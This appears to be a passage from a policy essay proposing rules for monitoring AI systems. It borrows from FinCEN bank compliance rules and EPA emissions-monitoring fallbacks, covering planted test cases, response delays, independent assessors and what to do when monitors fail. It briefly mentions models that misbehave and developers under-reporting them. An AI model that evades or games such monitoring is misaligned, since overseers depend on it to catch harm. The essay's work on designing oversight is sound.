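The comparison with banks fits AI companies better when they monitor customers for misuse than when they monitor the models themselves. A bank reports its customers, but a developer that reports a misbehaving model is reporting its own product, so developers are likely to report too little, while banks are likely to report too much.

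In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that resembles the proposals for approved compliance tools. Before acting against a bank, it would consider several factors, including whether the bank uses tools such as AI that show that its programme is effective. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) thus treats monitoring as one piece of evidence, not as a substitute for judgement. This seems about right, although FinCEN also shares banks' concerns about the burden of applying standard model-risk rules to these programmes. If it relaxes those rules, it will need another way to tell whether a tool works.

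FinCEN would generally not take enforcement action against a bank with a properly designed programme unless the bank had a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. This makes sense where one missed transaction does limited harm. An equivalent rule for AI would have to make clear that a single severe miss can count as a significant failure.

The proposal also requires independent testers with no conflicts of interest, but bars them from substituting their own subjective judgement for the bank's. The same limit in an AI rule could prevent an assessor from objecting that a developer had set its alarm threshold too high. BDO, an accounting and advisory firm, still listed the rule as a proposal in August 2026.

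### What a rule could require

A rule for AI monitoring could start by requiring developers to report separate coverage figures for training, testing, staff use and customer use, as GovAI recommends. Developers would base these figures on a list of systems that they have reconciled with their computing bills.

The developer should then report how many planted cases led to effective action, with separate results for each serious kind of harm. To show with 95% confidence that a pipeline catches at least 90% of cases like those in the test, the developer would need to catch 29 out of 29. To show at least 80%, it would need 14 out of 14. Tests of this size are practical, provided the cases are varied and the test also includes harmless ones.

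Developers should measure delay from the first warning anyone received until someone stopped the harm. In OpenAI's July incident, counting from the last alert would give a delay of hours rather than weeks. Developers should report their slowest responses as well as the average, because one slow response can cause most of the harm.

An outside assessor should choose the test cases and keep them secret until the test is over. The regulator could appoint the assessor and pay for the work through a fee on developers, so that the assessor depends less on the company. A company should not be able to withdraw from the test silently. The regulator should receive the full findings, and the public version should state what kind of information the company removed and why.

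Retesting is harder to arrange, because a full test before every update could delay useful improvements, including security fixes. When a plant replaces an instrument, the EPA lets it use the new instrument's data provisionally after a successful initial calibration, while it completes the other tests. If a major test fails, all of the provisional data become invalid. An AI developer could similarly run a short test before releasing an update and a full one within a month. If it failed the full test, it would lose any reduction in inspections it had earned for that period. For uses that could cause severe harm, the full test should come before release, since invalidating the results afterwards would not undo the harm.

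The rule also has to define which changes require a new test. Gasser and colleagues point to US guidance on medical devices, under which companies set out in advance the changes they expect to make and how they will validate them. AI developers could do the same for routine updates and get the regulator's agreement for anything outside the plan.

Finally, a company needs a fallback for when monitoring fails. Part 75 gives plants a strong reason to keep their instruments running, because the values they must report for missing hours become harsher as the gaps grow. An AI rule could follow the same pattern:

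| Share of operating hours with valid data | What a plant reports for missing sulphur dioxide readings | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95%, and a gap of no more than a day | Roughly the average of the readings before and after the gap | Run the monitor later on stored transcripts |
| 80% to 90% | The highest reading in the last 720 hours of valid data | Require human approval for risky actions |
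| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | Suspend high-risk uses until monitoring works again |

EPA lets plants fill gaps in their emissions monitoring data with lower values than it would otherwise require if they can show their pollution controls were working at the time. An AI regulator could make a similar exception for an agent that had no internet access and no permission to change anything important while its monitor was down.

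The fallback should also depend on how much harm stopping the system would do. A developer can usually pause a training run and resume it later. But a hospital that relies on an AI system to prioritise urgent scans may endanger patients by switching it off, so it needs enough trained staff to take over, and they should practise doing so before the monitor fails.
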